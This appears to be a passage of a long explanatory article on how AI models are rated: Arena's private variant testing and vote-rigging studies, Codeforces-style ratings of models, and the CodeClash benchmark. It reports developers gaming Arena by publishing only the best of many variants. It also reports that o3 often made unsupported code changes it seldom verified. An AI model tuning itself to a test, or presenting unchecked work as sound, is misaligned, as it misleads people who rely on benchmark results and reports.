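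Arena's public data leaves out private models, so Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it. Votes in battles where models are asked this don't count toward the ratings. The researchers found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, but none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for images.

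These counts are approximate, because models can be wrong about who made them. The period also came just before the Llama 4 launch, so 27 may be unusually high even for Meta. But the main complaint, that a company could test many variants and publish only the best one's score, doesn't depend on the exact number.

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies received far more battles than others. The highest share of a day's collected battles for any single model was about 34% for both Google and OpenAI, but 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. Each daily figure comes from only 100 to 200 battles, and the highest day overstates a model's usual share, but neither problem could explain a tenfold difference. More battles give a company more user prompts to study. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together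 received 29.7%.

Arena also retired models without notice. Its code listed 47 models as retired, but 205 of the 243 models appeared in an average of 10 or fewer battles over about seven weeks in March and April 2025. Among proprietary models, 80% were inactive or retired, compared with 88% to 89% of open ones.

Retiring models can distort the ratings of those that remain if the prompts change, as they did on Arena. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. If D was retired before the second task became common, B's early wins still counted but the two were never compared on the task where D was stronger, so B ranked too high and D too low.

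The researchers chose these win rates to illustrate the problem, so the simulation doesn't measure how far Arena's ratings were off. They also showed that ratings become unreliable when retiring models splits the pool into groups that are never compared with each other, but they didn't show that this happened on Arena.

### The best score from 27 equal models

Publishing only the best score gives a company an advantage even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose it tests 27 variants, and the random errors in their ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is typical after about 1,200 votes. Each variant then has a 2.5% chance of being rated at least 19.6 points too high. The chance that the best of the 27 ratings is at least that much too high is 1 − 0.975^27, or about 50%.

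The average error of the best rating is

expected error = σ × e(N)

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and e(N) is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Equal variants tested | e(N) | Expected error of the best rating, if σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
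| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

Instead of e(N), Singh and colleagues use its upper bound, √(2 ln N), which gives 26 points rather than 20 for 27 variants.

A 20-point error raises the expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 53%. That is enough to decide first place when several leading models are within 13 points of each other, as in Arena's July 2025 example. But the tenth model in that example was 63 points behind the first, so chance alone could hardly have lifted Maverick from 32nd to second, and its ranks differed mainly because Arena had rated two different models.

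Singh and colleagues tested this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, under two names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. The 17-point gap is within the margin of error, which was about 20 points for each score. But a company that published only the higher score would still have ranked four places higher, by luck, than if it had published only the lower one.

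### Choosing a model that voters prefer

Real variants are rarely equal, and private testing also helps a company find the one that voters like most. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 variants vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the random errors still have a standard deviation of 10. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of

√(20² + 10²) = 22.4

The highest-scoring of the 27 variants should score about 45 points above the average variant. Random error accounts for a fifth of the variance (100 out of 500), and therefore for a fifth of the expected lead, or 9 points. With new voters, the lead would shrink to about 36 points, which reflects a real preference for this variant.

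The size of this lead depends heavily on how much the variants differ. In simulations, Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 100 points from ten variants and, separately, about 50 points from 20 variants. The variants' measured ratings would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 points to produce the second.

They had little evidence from real models to settle the matter. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097 on Arena, which makes a standard deviation of 27 plausible. But one pair is not enough to estimate the spread among variants from Meta or any other developer.

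Even a lasting lead may not come from greater ability, because voters might prefer a variant for its writing style rather than its reasoning. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model to see how much a company could gain by tuning a model to Arena. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data, and the rest came from Cohere's own collection.

They tested the three versions on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from Arena. For each prompt, GPT-4o chose between the version's answer and Llama-3.1-8B's. They also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

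| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The version with the most Arena data gained the equivalent of about 200 rating points against the same opponent, while its exam score fell slightly. A relative score can therefore rise a lot without any rise on an absolute measure of knowledge.

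But the model may have improved in ways that MMLU doesn't measure. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and this kind of training mainly changes how a model answers. A model that learns to follow instructions or explain itself better would gain on Arena-Hard and not on MMLU, and its users would still benefit. Singh and colleagues regard the result as evidence of overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted to one test instead of learning a general skill. Telling the two explanations apart would require prompts from people who don't use Arena, and judges who check whether the answers are correct.

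### Arena's reply

Arena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It estimated that the gain from chance was only about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. The formula above gives 14 points, since 3,000 votes reduce the standard deviation of the errors to about 6.3. The two sides roughly agree on the size of this gain. The much larger figures apply only if the variants differ in strength.

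As Arena also argued, the chance gain disappears as new votes arrive, but it does so slowly if the old votes still count. If the best of 27 variants starts 20 points too high after 1,200 votes and then receives 2,000 new ones, its combined rating will still be about 7.5 points too high. Calculating the rating from only the new votes would remove the error at once.

Arena sees finding the better variant as a benefit. *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical note on the simulation, describes helping to select the best model as part of what a benchmark is for. This is a good argument if the company releases the model it tested, because users then get a better product. It is less convincing when people use the leaderboard to compare companies. A company that picks the best of 27 variants may rank above one that entered a single model, even if its models are worse on average.

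Arena correctly pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B overlapped, so neither score was faulty. But developers who test privately and choose the higher score are exploiting this normal variation, so the overlap doesn't answer the objection to that practice.

Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues replied in their paper that Cohere had submitted its variants as part of the study and had never tested privately before then. Arena also promised to "explicitly state" in a future policy that everyone may test multiple variants, which suggests that this was not clear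 in the existing rules.

The disagreement over open models' share of the data is mostly about what counts as open. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and put the true share at 40.9%. The lower figure covers only models with fully open-source licences. Adding the open-weight models in the published paper brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena explained the unequal sampling by saying that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. Its weighting of votes addresses the effect on ratings but not the extra data that some companies receive. One of the models that reached a 34% sampling share was Enigma, an unreleased Google model, so its high share did not come from a place on the public leaderboard.

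Arena was right that the training experiment did not show a gain on Arena itself, because the experiment used Arena-Hard, a fixed set of prompts on which an AI judge scores the answers. Singh and colleagues chose Arena-Hard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still exaggerate the progress of a model trained on prompts similar to the test's. The experiment makes a large gain on Arena plausible but does not establish its size.

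### The current rules

Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag on September 18, 2025. It marks the score of any model that Arena tested anonymously before the model's release, and stays until the model has received enough new votes. Arena had originally planned to tag a score only if the company had tested more than 10 variants at once, and to remove the tag after 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers more models, but Arena no longer specifies the number of votes.

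Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, contains further rules, which address some of the criticisms much better than others.

| Criticism | Rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| The rated model may differ from the released one | For an early release on Arena, the company must confirm in writing that they are identical; Arena removes the model if they differ |
| A rated model may never become public | A model on early release must become public within two weeks of its score, and Arena must have access to it for at least 30 days |
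| Luck in private tests can raise the published score | The score is preliminary until the model has enough new votes |
| Companies can hide poor results | Still possible for unreleased models |
| Companies can test any number of variants | No fixed limit, though Arena's capacity may impose one |
| Some models get many more battles | Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones can get more |
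| Models disappear without notice | Arena keeps a public list of retired models |
| Arena retires open models more often | No requirement to retire equal shares of open and proprietary models |

Under the rule on identical models, Meta could not have kept second place with one version of Maverick while releasing another. It could still have tuned a model to voters' tastes, provided it released that model. On Arena, companies can also choose a public model's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that can affect the length and tone of every answer.

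Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and suggested a limit of three variants at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the model's developer can't stop the test or prevent publication of the score, but a developer can withdraw an unreleased model at any time. Readers therefore still can't tell whether a new model was its developer's only entry or the best of 27.

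The policy also does not specify whether votes cast before a release count toward the final score. Arena can exclude them. In July 2026, according to its changelog, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards. Excluding pre-release votes for every privately tested model would remove the gain due to chance from its score.

### Dishonest votes

Two groups have measured the risk from dishonest votes on offline copies of Arena, without interfering with the real site.

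*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that roughly a thousand votes could raise or lower a chosen model's position. This assumes that the manipulator can recognise which model wrote an answer, which the researchers did with more than 95% accuracy. Any one model appears in only about 1% of battles, so a manipulator would need many more than a thousand battles to cast those votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites the same research for figures of more than 10,000 battles to move a low-ranked model up one place and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one.

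Min and colleagues found that a more efficient approach could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. Their simulation used about 1.7 million historical votes on 129 models and also relied on recognising the models from their answers. In one demonstration, about 27,000 ordinary votes moved Microsoft's Phi-3-small up one place, while manipulated votes moved it up 15.

These numbers are much larger than the two votes whose removal changed the leader in the study by Huang and colleagues. A manipulator can add votes but can't delete other people's most influential ones. A model's rating is also harder to move when it already has many votes. New models are more exposed, because Arena may list them after as few as 1,000 votes.

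Arena already had bot protection, limits on votes from each internet address and checks for malicious users. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation* describes work with Arena to add further defences, and estimates that they make manipulation substantially more expensive. Arena then added the filter for anomalous voting patterns in September 2025. Neither study looked for manipulation on the live site, so their results don't show how many dishonest votes Arena receives or how many its filters miss.

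## Codeforces: placing models on a human rating scale

Arena's ratings depend on voters' tastes and on which other models are in the pool. Programming contests avoid both issues because a program either passes its tests or fails them, and thousands of people already have ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts live contests. An evaluator can give a model the problems from a past contest, work out where it would have placed among the human contestants, and calculate a rating from that place.

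A Codeforces rating looks more absolute than an Arena score because the pool is human, so a model's rating stays the same when a rival company releases a better model. The scale also has a meaning outside AI. A rating of 1600 puts a person in the top 11% of active participants and 2400 in the top 1%, according to *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026).

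### From a place to a rating

Codeforces extends Elo's method to contests with many participants. The site's founder published the rules: Mike Mirzayanov (2015), in *Open Codeforces Rating System*, defines a contestant's expected place as

expected place = 1 + sum over all other contestants i of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − R(i)) / 400))

Here r is the contestant's own rating and R(i) is the rating of contestant i. Each term in the sum is the usual Elo probability that contestant i finishes higher. To rate a model, an evaluator finds the r at which the model's expected place equals its actual place.

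Suppose four people rated 1400, 1600, 1800 and 2000 enter a contest, and a model finishes third out of five.

| Trial rating for the model | Chance that 1400 finishes above it | 1600 | 1800 | 2000 | Expected place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 24% | 50% | 76% | 91% | 3.41 |
| 1700 | 15% | 36% | 64% | 85% | 3.00 |
| 1800 | 9% | 24% | 50% | 76% | 2.59 |

The model's rating for this contest is 1700. Second place would have given it 1958, and first place would have given it no finite rating, as happens with a perfect record in a Bradley-Terry fit.

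Some evaluators leave out the "1 +" at the start of the equation. In this tiny field, that would lower the third-place rating from 1700 to 1442. Among thousands of contestants, the change is usually negligible except at the very top, where it gives the winner a finite rating.

A person's official rating changes more gradually. If someone with an expected place of 100th finishes 25th, Codeforces takes the geometric mean of the two places, which is 50, and finds the rating that would give an expected place of 50th. It then moves the person's rating only halfway there. It also adjusts everyone's changes after each contest to limit inflation. Evaluators skip these steps for models and usually average the ratings from several contests. *Solvita* (2026), which describes a system for solving contest problems, calls its rating a contest-local estimate, not an official account rating. Most published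 Codeforces ratings of models are estimates of this kind.

### CodeElo and the first reasoning models

Early results were rankings rather than ratings. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reported that AlphaCode finished on average within the top 54.3% in simulations of ten contests, each with more than 5,000 participants. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reported rapid progress in models trained to reason at length before answering.

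| System | Estimated rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, a version trained further for contests | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with its full method for choosing submissions | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, an early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

Outside researchers had trouble checking such figures. Codeforces keeps most of its tests private, and some problems have several correct answers, which only a special checking program can mark. CodeElo, a benchmark released in January 2025, avoided both difficulties by submitting the models' programs to Codeforces. It used problems from the previous six months of contests and calculated ratings comparable to those of human contestants.

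That same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a rating of 2029 for its R1 model, better than 96.3% of contestants, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

### Ratings above 3000

By 2026, the leading laboratories were reporting ratings that only a few people have ever reached. In February, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announcement reported a rating of 3455 for that model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reported 3206 for V4-Pro, a rating that would rank 23rd among people on the Codeforces leaderboard. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported 3471 for a newer model.

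The laboratories obtained these ratings in different ways. *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's method, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on a smaller model from the chip company NVIDIA, describes another.

| Model | Problems | Attempts per problem | Treatment of failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12 Division 1 contests | 10, chosen from 1,162 candidates | Median score of people with the same number of failures |
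| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 222 problems with difficulty above 1500 | 1 | None to count |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 40 Division 1 and Division 2 contests | Up to 8 | Expected number of failures |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14 Division 1 contests | 10, drawn at random from 32 | Average over random orders |

The 249-point gap between Deep Think and V4-Pro therefore doesn't measure how much better Deep Think is. Comparing models within one laboratory's test is safer. On DeepSeek's 14 contests, V4-Pro scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro (3052) and barely higher than GPT-5.4 (3168).

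Even when the same company reports a model's rating, it can change between reports. The September report lists V4-Pro at 3348, up from 3206, and the smaller V4-Flash at 3289, up from 3052. DeepSeek may have used new contests or updated the models, since its first report covered preview versions. The new model's 3471 is 265 points above V4-Pro's original rating and 123 points above its September rating.

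### A test of the test

In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's rating depends on choices that evaluators often don't report. Of 79 contests from February to September 2025, they kept the 37 for which they could check answers to every problem, 260 problems in all. Codeforces' private tests were unavailable, so they had language models write difficult inputs and ran the official solutions on them to get the correct outputs. This increased the number of tests from 649 published samples to 13,691.

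Some problems accept more than one answer. The researchers found these by comparing the outputs of three accepted human solutions, and DeepSeek-R1 then wrote programs to check the answers.

They tested DeepSeek v3.1, Qwen3 235B, MiniMax-M2, Kimi K2 and o4-mini. Each of the three experiments used only eight of the 37 contests, two from each of Codeforces' four divisions. Division 1 is for the highest-rated contestants and Division 4 for the lowest.

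### The order of submissions

Codeforces deducts points for each failed attempt before the first success, but not for later failures, so the score depends on the order of submissions. A person submits programs in a definite order, but a model can generate nine at once, and the evaluator then has to decide which one counts as first.

Suppose one of the model's nine solutions is correct. If the evaluator submits it last instead of first, the model has eight failed submissions instead of none, and its contest score is 400 points lower, at 50 points per failure. The model then ranks below everyone whose score falls between those two scores, and its rating is lower too.

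Zheng and colleagues compared the best and worst possible orders for three, six and nine programs per problem. The largest difference was 394 rating points, for Qwen3 in a Division 2 contest. The largest differences for other models were 320 points for o4-mini, 284 for MiniMax-M2 and 236 for DeepSeek v3.1.

These are extremes, and the average difference for DeepSeek v3.1 was 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine. Order has no effect on problems the model always or never solves, and more attempts allow more failures before a success.

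Evaluators can remove this effect almost entirely. If k of N programs are correct and the order is random, the expected number of failures before the first success is

(N − k) / (k + 1)

If one of nine programs is correct and the order is random, a model submits an average of 4 wrong programs before the correct one, compared with 0 in the best case and 8 in the worst. NVIDIA used the formula for this average in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), and DeepSeek averaged over random orders for V4. Submission order is therefore a good reason to distrust a Codeforces rating with no published method, but not every Codeforces rating.

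### Why an easier division can give a lower rating

The second experiment produced much larger differences. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2 but 948 in Division 4, a gap of 1,122 points. Kimi K2 scored 2388.5 in Division 1 and 1500.5 in Division 4, and MiniMax-M2 scored 2054 and 1500.5 in the same divisions.

It seems odd that easy problems would lower a rating. Zheng and colleagues describe difficulty as an explicit part of the rating update, but Mirzayanov's equation contains only places and ratings. Difficulty affects the rating indirectly, through who enters the contest and through the scores that determine their places.

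If everyone in the field has the same rating R, the equation simplifies to

r = R + 400 × log10(number finishing below the model / number finishing above it)

One mistake lowers a model's rating far more in an easy contest than in a harder one. If 10,000 people, all rated 1000, enter an easy contest, a model earns a rating of 2070 only if no more than about 21 of them finish above it. If it fails one easy problem and 500 people solve everything, its rating drops to about 1510. In a harder contest with 10,000 people rated 1700, a model can earn 2070 with about 1,060 people above it.

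Models and people don't always find the same problems hard. Codeforces gives each problem a difficulty rating, set so that a person with the same rating has a 50% chance of solving it. In OpenAI's tests, o3 solved one problem rated 2900 in 690 of 1,162 attempts, but solved another rated 2000 only once in 1,162. On this scale, a person with o3's rating of 2724 has a 27% chance of solving the first problem and a 98% chance of solving the second. A single rating therefore describes o3 less well than it describes a typical human contestant.

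However, most models got higher ratings in easier divisions on *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), another benchmark of contest problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1695 in Division 4 and 1402 in Division 1, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 1273 to 805. *LiveCodeBench Pro* attributes the drop to hard contests needing original observations, whereas easy ones mostly need knowledge and logic. But o4-mini-high scored about the same in both divisions, at 2052 and 2040.

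The results from *When Elo Lies* don't form a simple trend either. DeepSeek v3.1 scored 1098 and 909 in its two Division 1 contests, nearly as low as its Division 4 average. With only two contests per division, one bad result can dominate the average. MiniMax-M2's Division 1 ratings had a standard deviation of 1,352, so the two were about 1,900 points apart, and its average of 2054 was about 950 points from each.

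### DeepSeek-R1 at 2029 and 1530

Zheng and colleagues introduce the problem using the example of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek first rated at 2029 and later at 1530. The two tests used different divisions. DeepSeek calculated the 2029 from ten Division 2 contests, while NVIDIA's *DeepSeek R1 0528* page, which reproduces the later model card, labels the 1530 "Codeforces-Div1". Zheng and colleagues, however, present the 1530 as a revision for the same version of the model.

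DeepSeek's updated model, R1-0528, scored 1930 on the Division 1 test, 400 points higher than the original R1 on the same test. The original R1's score of 2029 came from a different test, so a reader who overlooks the label could mistake the 99-point difference for a decline.

Division can't account for every discrepancy. *LiveCodeBench Pro* rated R1 at 1191 in Division 2, 838 points below DeepSeek's own figure for that division. Differences in the contests, the tests and the number of attempts could all contribute.

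### Running the same contest again

A language model may solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. In the third experiment, each model attempted the same eight contests three times. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832 in the first run, 1503 in the second and 1483 in the third, a range of 349 points. DeepSeek v3.1's averages varied by 215 points and Kimi K2's by only 29.

The largest change in a single contest was 1,348 points, when DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in a Division 1 contest in one run and none in another. A small change in rank has a large effect on the rating near the bottom of the field, just as it does near the top. Among 1,000 people rated 2000, a model that beats half of them is rated 2000, but one that beats only one person is rated about 800. In Division 1, solving a single problem can account for much of that difference. A 1,348-point change in one contest changes an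 eight-contest average by about 169 points.

This also weakens the result on divisions. If chance alone can move the rating from one contest by 1,348 points, some of the 1,122-point gap between two pairs of contests may also be due to chance.

NVIDIA found similar variation between contests. Its 14-billion-parameter model earned more than 2600 in one round and less than 1000 in another, where it solved nothing despite eight attempts at each problem. NVIDIA averaged the model's ratings over 51 contests. If a model's contest ratings have a standard deviation of 500 points, the average has a standard error of about 354 points after two contests, 134 after 14 and 70 after 51. Comparing models on the same contests removes some of this error, because a contest that is unusually hard for one model is often hard for the others.

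The study has other weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that its generated tests can miss unusual cases and accept wrong programs, which would raise the ratings. The experiments on divisions and repeated runs used the worst submission order, which lowers the ratings. The paper's division counts add up to 35 contests, not 37. These weaknesses don't undermine the main finding that a rating needs a description of its test, but the three maximum figures don't show how far off a carefully averaged rating is likely to be.

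### What the human pool adds

Unlike an Arena score, a Codeforces rating can be converted into a percentile among human competitors. OpenAI could report that o3 would rank among the top 200 active participants, and that the best humans still solved more problems, with success rates above 85%. These comparisons were useful even to readers who had never used another model.

A percentile compares a model only with the people in the pool. OpenAI's o1-ioi reached the 98th percentile on Codeforces but only the 49th at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for the best secondary-school programmers from each country. The problems and scoring also differed, but ranking in the middle of an elite field can take more skill than ranking near the top of an open contest.

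The human scale also becomes less precise above the best people. According to Mirzayanov, the top contestant before one contest in 2015 was rated 3503 and had an expected place of about 1.7. At that level, a model's rating depends on whether one or two particular people beat it. If two models win every contest, the equation gives no finite rating for either, even if one solves much harder problems.

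### Attempts and computing time

A model's Codeforces rating depends partly on how much computation the evaluator allows, whereas a human contestant works alone for a fixed time. OpenAI raised o1-ioi's rating from 1807 to 2092 by generating many programs and filtering out those that failed the public tests, and to 2214 with its full method for choosing submissions, all without changing the underlying model. More reasoning can also raise a rating. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 2919 at its "High" setting and 3206 at "Max".

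The number of submissions allowed also affects a model's score. At the Olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that human contestants get. With 10,000, it would have scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal.

Codeforces also rewards speed, and there is no obvious way to time a model that can work on every problem at once. OpenAI and DeepSeek gave each solved problem the median score of the people who solved it with the same number of failed attempts. The published rating therefore estimates how well the model's programs would place at a typical human pace, and doesn't reflect the model's actual speed or the cost of producing the programs. OpenAI said o3 would have rated higher if scored on its actual thinking time on a very large cluster.

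### Contest skill and other programming

Contest problems are short and self-contained, with a precise statement and automatic tests, while most professional programming involves changing large existing programs. SWE-bench Verified tests that skill with 500 real problems from software projects, and its scores can differ sharply from Codeforces ratings.

In DeepSeek's comparison from January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Codeforces rating of only 717 but solved 50.8% of the SWE-bench tasks. R1 was rated 2029, which is 1,312 points higher, but solved 49.2%. DeepSeek's previous model, V3, was rated 1134 and solved 42.0%, so R1 gained 895 rating points but only about 7 percentage points in software repair. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the small gain in software repair to limited reinforcement learning on software projects, which DeepSeek had done little of because testing them takes so long.

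The two skills can also improve together. From o1 to o3, OpenAI's Codeforces rating rose by 1,051 points and its SWE-bench score by 22.8 percentage points. But more reasoning time on its own seems to help much more in contests. Changing V4-Pro's reasoning setting from "High" to "Max" added 287 points to its Codeforces rating but raised its SWE-bench score only from 79.4% to 80.6%.

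## CodeClash: models ranked against each other and against human programs

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for programming with open-ended goals. Much real software has goals of this kind, such as keeping more users or earning more money, and programmers have to work out for themselves how to get closer to them. A Codeforces problem, by contrast, is finished once a program passes its tests. In CodeClash, language models write programs that compete with each other, and the results are converted into Elo ratings. The researchers also set models against human-written programs, which don't change, so the ratings can be compared with a fixed standard.

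### Fifteen rounds of editing and competing

Two models compete in a tournament of 15 rounds. Each has its own codebase, which initially contains documentation and a simple working program. In each round, both models get up to 30 turns to edit their codebases by running commands. Their programs then play each other, usually 1,000 times, and the program that wins more games wins the round. A program that doesn't run loses to one that does.

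The models do not play the games themselves, and their only memory of earlier rounds is what they wrote in their files. They can read the logs of past simulations but not the opponent's code.

CodeClash has six games, called arenas. In BattleSnake, snakes compete to outlast each other on a grid. In Core War, small programs compete to disable each other inside a shared memory. Halite is a contest for territory, RoboCode is a tank battle, RobotRumble is a fight between teams of robots, and the sixth is no-limit Texas Hold'em.

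Each of the 28 possible pairs of the eight models played 10 tournaments in each arena, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. Yang and colleagues fitted the ratings jointly to the tournament wins by maximum likelihood and set the average to 1200.

| Model | Overall | BattleSnake | Core War | Halite | Poker | RoboCode | RobotRumble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1470 | 1641 | 1408 | 1248 | 1361 | 1423 |
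| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1339 | 1199 | 1522 | 1599 | 1409 | 1293 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1357 | 1348 | 1576 | 1277 | 1338 | 1309 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1253 | 1339 | 1111 | 1233 | 1033 | 1361 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 1369 | 926 | 1185 | 1429 | 1217 | 1092 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1115 | 1043 | 1186 | 978 | 1315 | 1044 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | 833 | 1170 | 824 | 886 | 1033 | 1016 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | 860 | 929 | 784 | 945 | 890 | 1057 |

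Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-5 by 29 points overall, which means it is expected to win 54% of their tournaments. When the researchers redrew the tournaments at random and refitted the ratings 1,000 times, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in about 90% of the samples. The overall ratings don't show the large differences between arenas. For example, GPT-5 mini is second at poker and last in Core War.

A small but steady advantage can also produce a large rating gap, because these ratings predict who will win a tournament, not how often one program beats another in a single simulation. If one program wins 53% of simulations against another, with no draws, a rating based on single simulations would put it 21 points ahead. But it would win the majority in about 97% of rounds of 1,000 simulations, so a rating based on rounds would put it about 600 points ahead.

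The paper's appendix describes the ratings as "absolute model strengths", but they are relative to the other seven models. A model can rate highly despite poor working habits if its opponents' habits are no better. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 review the models' work, and its labels matched the majority view of three human reviewers in 88% to 94% of a sample. o3 came third even though, in almost 80% of rounds, it made changes that nothing in the logs or its own tests supported. It checked whether its changes worked in only about one round in five, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 56% of rounds, more than any other model.

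### A human program that never changed

RobotRumble has a public leaderboard of human-written programs. On October 31, 2025, the best one with public code was gigachad, by a user called entropicdrifter. Yang and colleagues ran 10 tournaments between gigachad and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the highest RobotRumble rating of the eight models. Claude could revise its program before every round, while gigachad stayed the same.

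Claude won none of its 150 rounds against the human program, and none of the 37,500 simulations in those rounds (250 per round). Its rating of 1423 did not reflect this gap because the rating pool contained no human programs. The result covers only one program in one arena, but it shows that the best model in a pool can be far below a good human standard.

### The human ladders

The researchers then built CC:Ladder, a longer scale made up of 58 human programs for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War. They ranked the programs by running each against every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results. This ranking is therefore also relative, but the programs stay fixed while the models change.

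A model starts with the code of the weakest human program and plays seven rounds against its current opponent, editing its code before each round. According to the appendix, it advances if it wins at least three of the seven rounds, including the last, but the main text requires a majority. The model keeps its code as it moves up, and its run ends at the first opponent it fails to beat. Its score is the rank of the highest opponent it defeated, and the researchers report the best of five runs.

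CodeClash also tested three of the models with SWE-agent, a set of programming tools that offers more than the plain command line used in the main experiment. Those scores are the best of three runs.

| Model | Core War rating | Core War ladder (of 264) | With SWE-agent | RobotRumble rating | RobotRumble ladder (of 58) | With SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1641 | 205 | 205 | 1423 | 43 | 44 |
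| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1043 | 233 | 233 | 1044 | 54 | 54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 926 | 260 | 262 | 1092 | 57 | 57 |

None of the three models finished either ladder, and the one with the highest rating has the lowest score on both. Claude's 715-point lead over GPT-5 mini in Core War implies that Claude would win 98% of their tournaments, but GPT-5 mini finished 55 places above Claude on the Core War ladder, if a higher rank means a stronger opponent.

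### Which way the ranks run

Higher seems to be better, because the appendix orders the human programs from weakest to strongest and describes the SWE-agent scores that are one or two places higher as marginally better.

Other evidence suggests that rank 1 may be the strongest program, as on most leaderboards:

- Yang and colleagues write that the ladder results are "broadly consistent" with the main ratings. If higher is better, these three models contradict that. If lower is better, their order in Core War matches their ratings exactly, and in RobotRumble only Gemini and GPT-5 mini swap places, with ratings 48 points apart.
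- The appendix says that the ladder costs much less to run than the main tournaments. To climb past 260 opponents at seven rounds each, GPT-5 mini would have needed about 1,800 rounds in a single run. All its Core War tournaments together took 1,050.
- A score of 57 in RobotRumble would mean that GPT-5 mini had beaten the second-best human program, in an arena where the top-rated model couldn't win a single simulation against gigachad.

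If rank 1 is the strongest, Claude beat the 60 weakest Core War programs, Gemini the 32 weakest and GPT-5 mini only the five weakest. There would then be no reversal, and the models would be much further behind human programmers than the scores suggest.

This reading fits the results better, though it means that the appendix's description of the scores is wrong. The paper has at least one other error of this kind, since an experiment with visible opponent code is set in Core War in the main text and in Halite in the appendix. The project has published its ranked lists of human programs, so anyone can check which end is stronger by running a few programs from each. Until someone does, the Core War scores are weak evidence that ratings among models can reverse against human opponents.

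### If the reversal is real

If higher is better after all, chance in the ratings couldn't explain the reversal. The standard errors are 73 points for Claude and 50 for GPT-5 mini, and the gap between the two ratings is about eight times their combined error.

The rule about the last round could end a good run early. A model must win the last of seven rounds to get past an opponent, so a model that wins 99% of its rounds would have only about a 13% chance of getting past 205 opponents in a row. One careless edit before a final round could therefore lower a model's rank by dozens of places. But such accidents would stop different runs at very different ranks, and the best scores hardly changed when the researchers repeated the test with SWE-agent. Claude and Gemini stopped at the same Core War opponents both times, which suggests that those particular programs were blocking them.

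Taking the best of five runs favours a model with erratic results, just as publishing the best of several private variants does on Arena. GPT-5 mini's best score could have come from one excellent run alongside four poor ones. But it reached at least 260 with both sets of tools, while Claude never got past 205 in eight runs. If Claude had an even chance of passing 205 in each run, the probability of eight failures would be 0.4%. Luck in the best run is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

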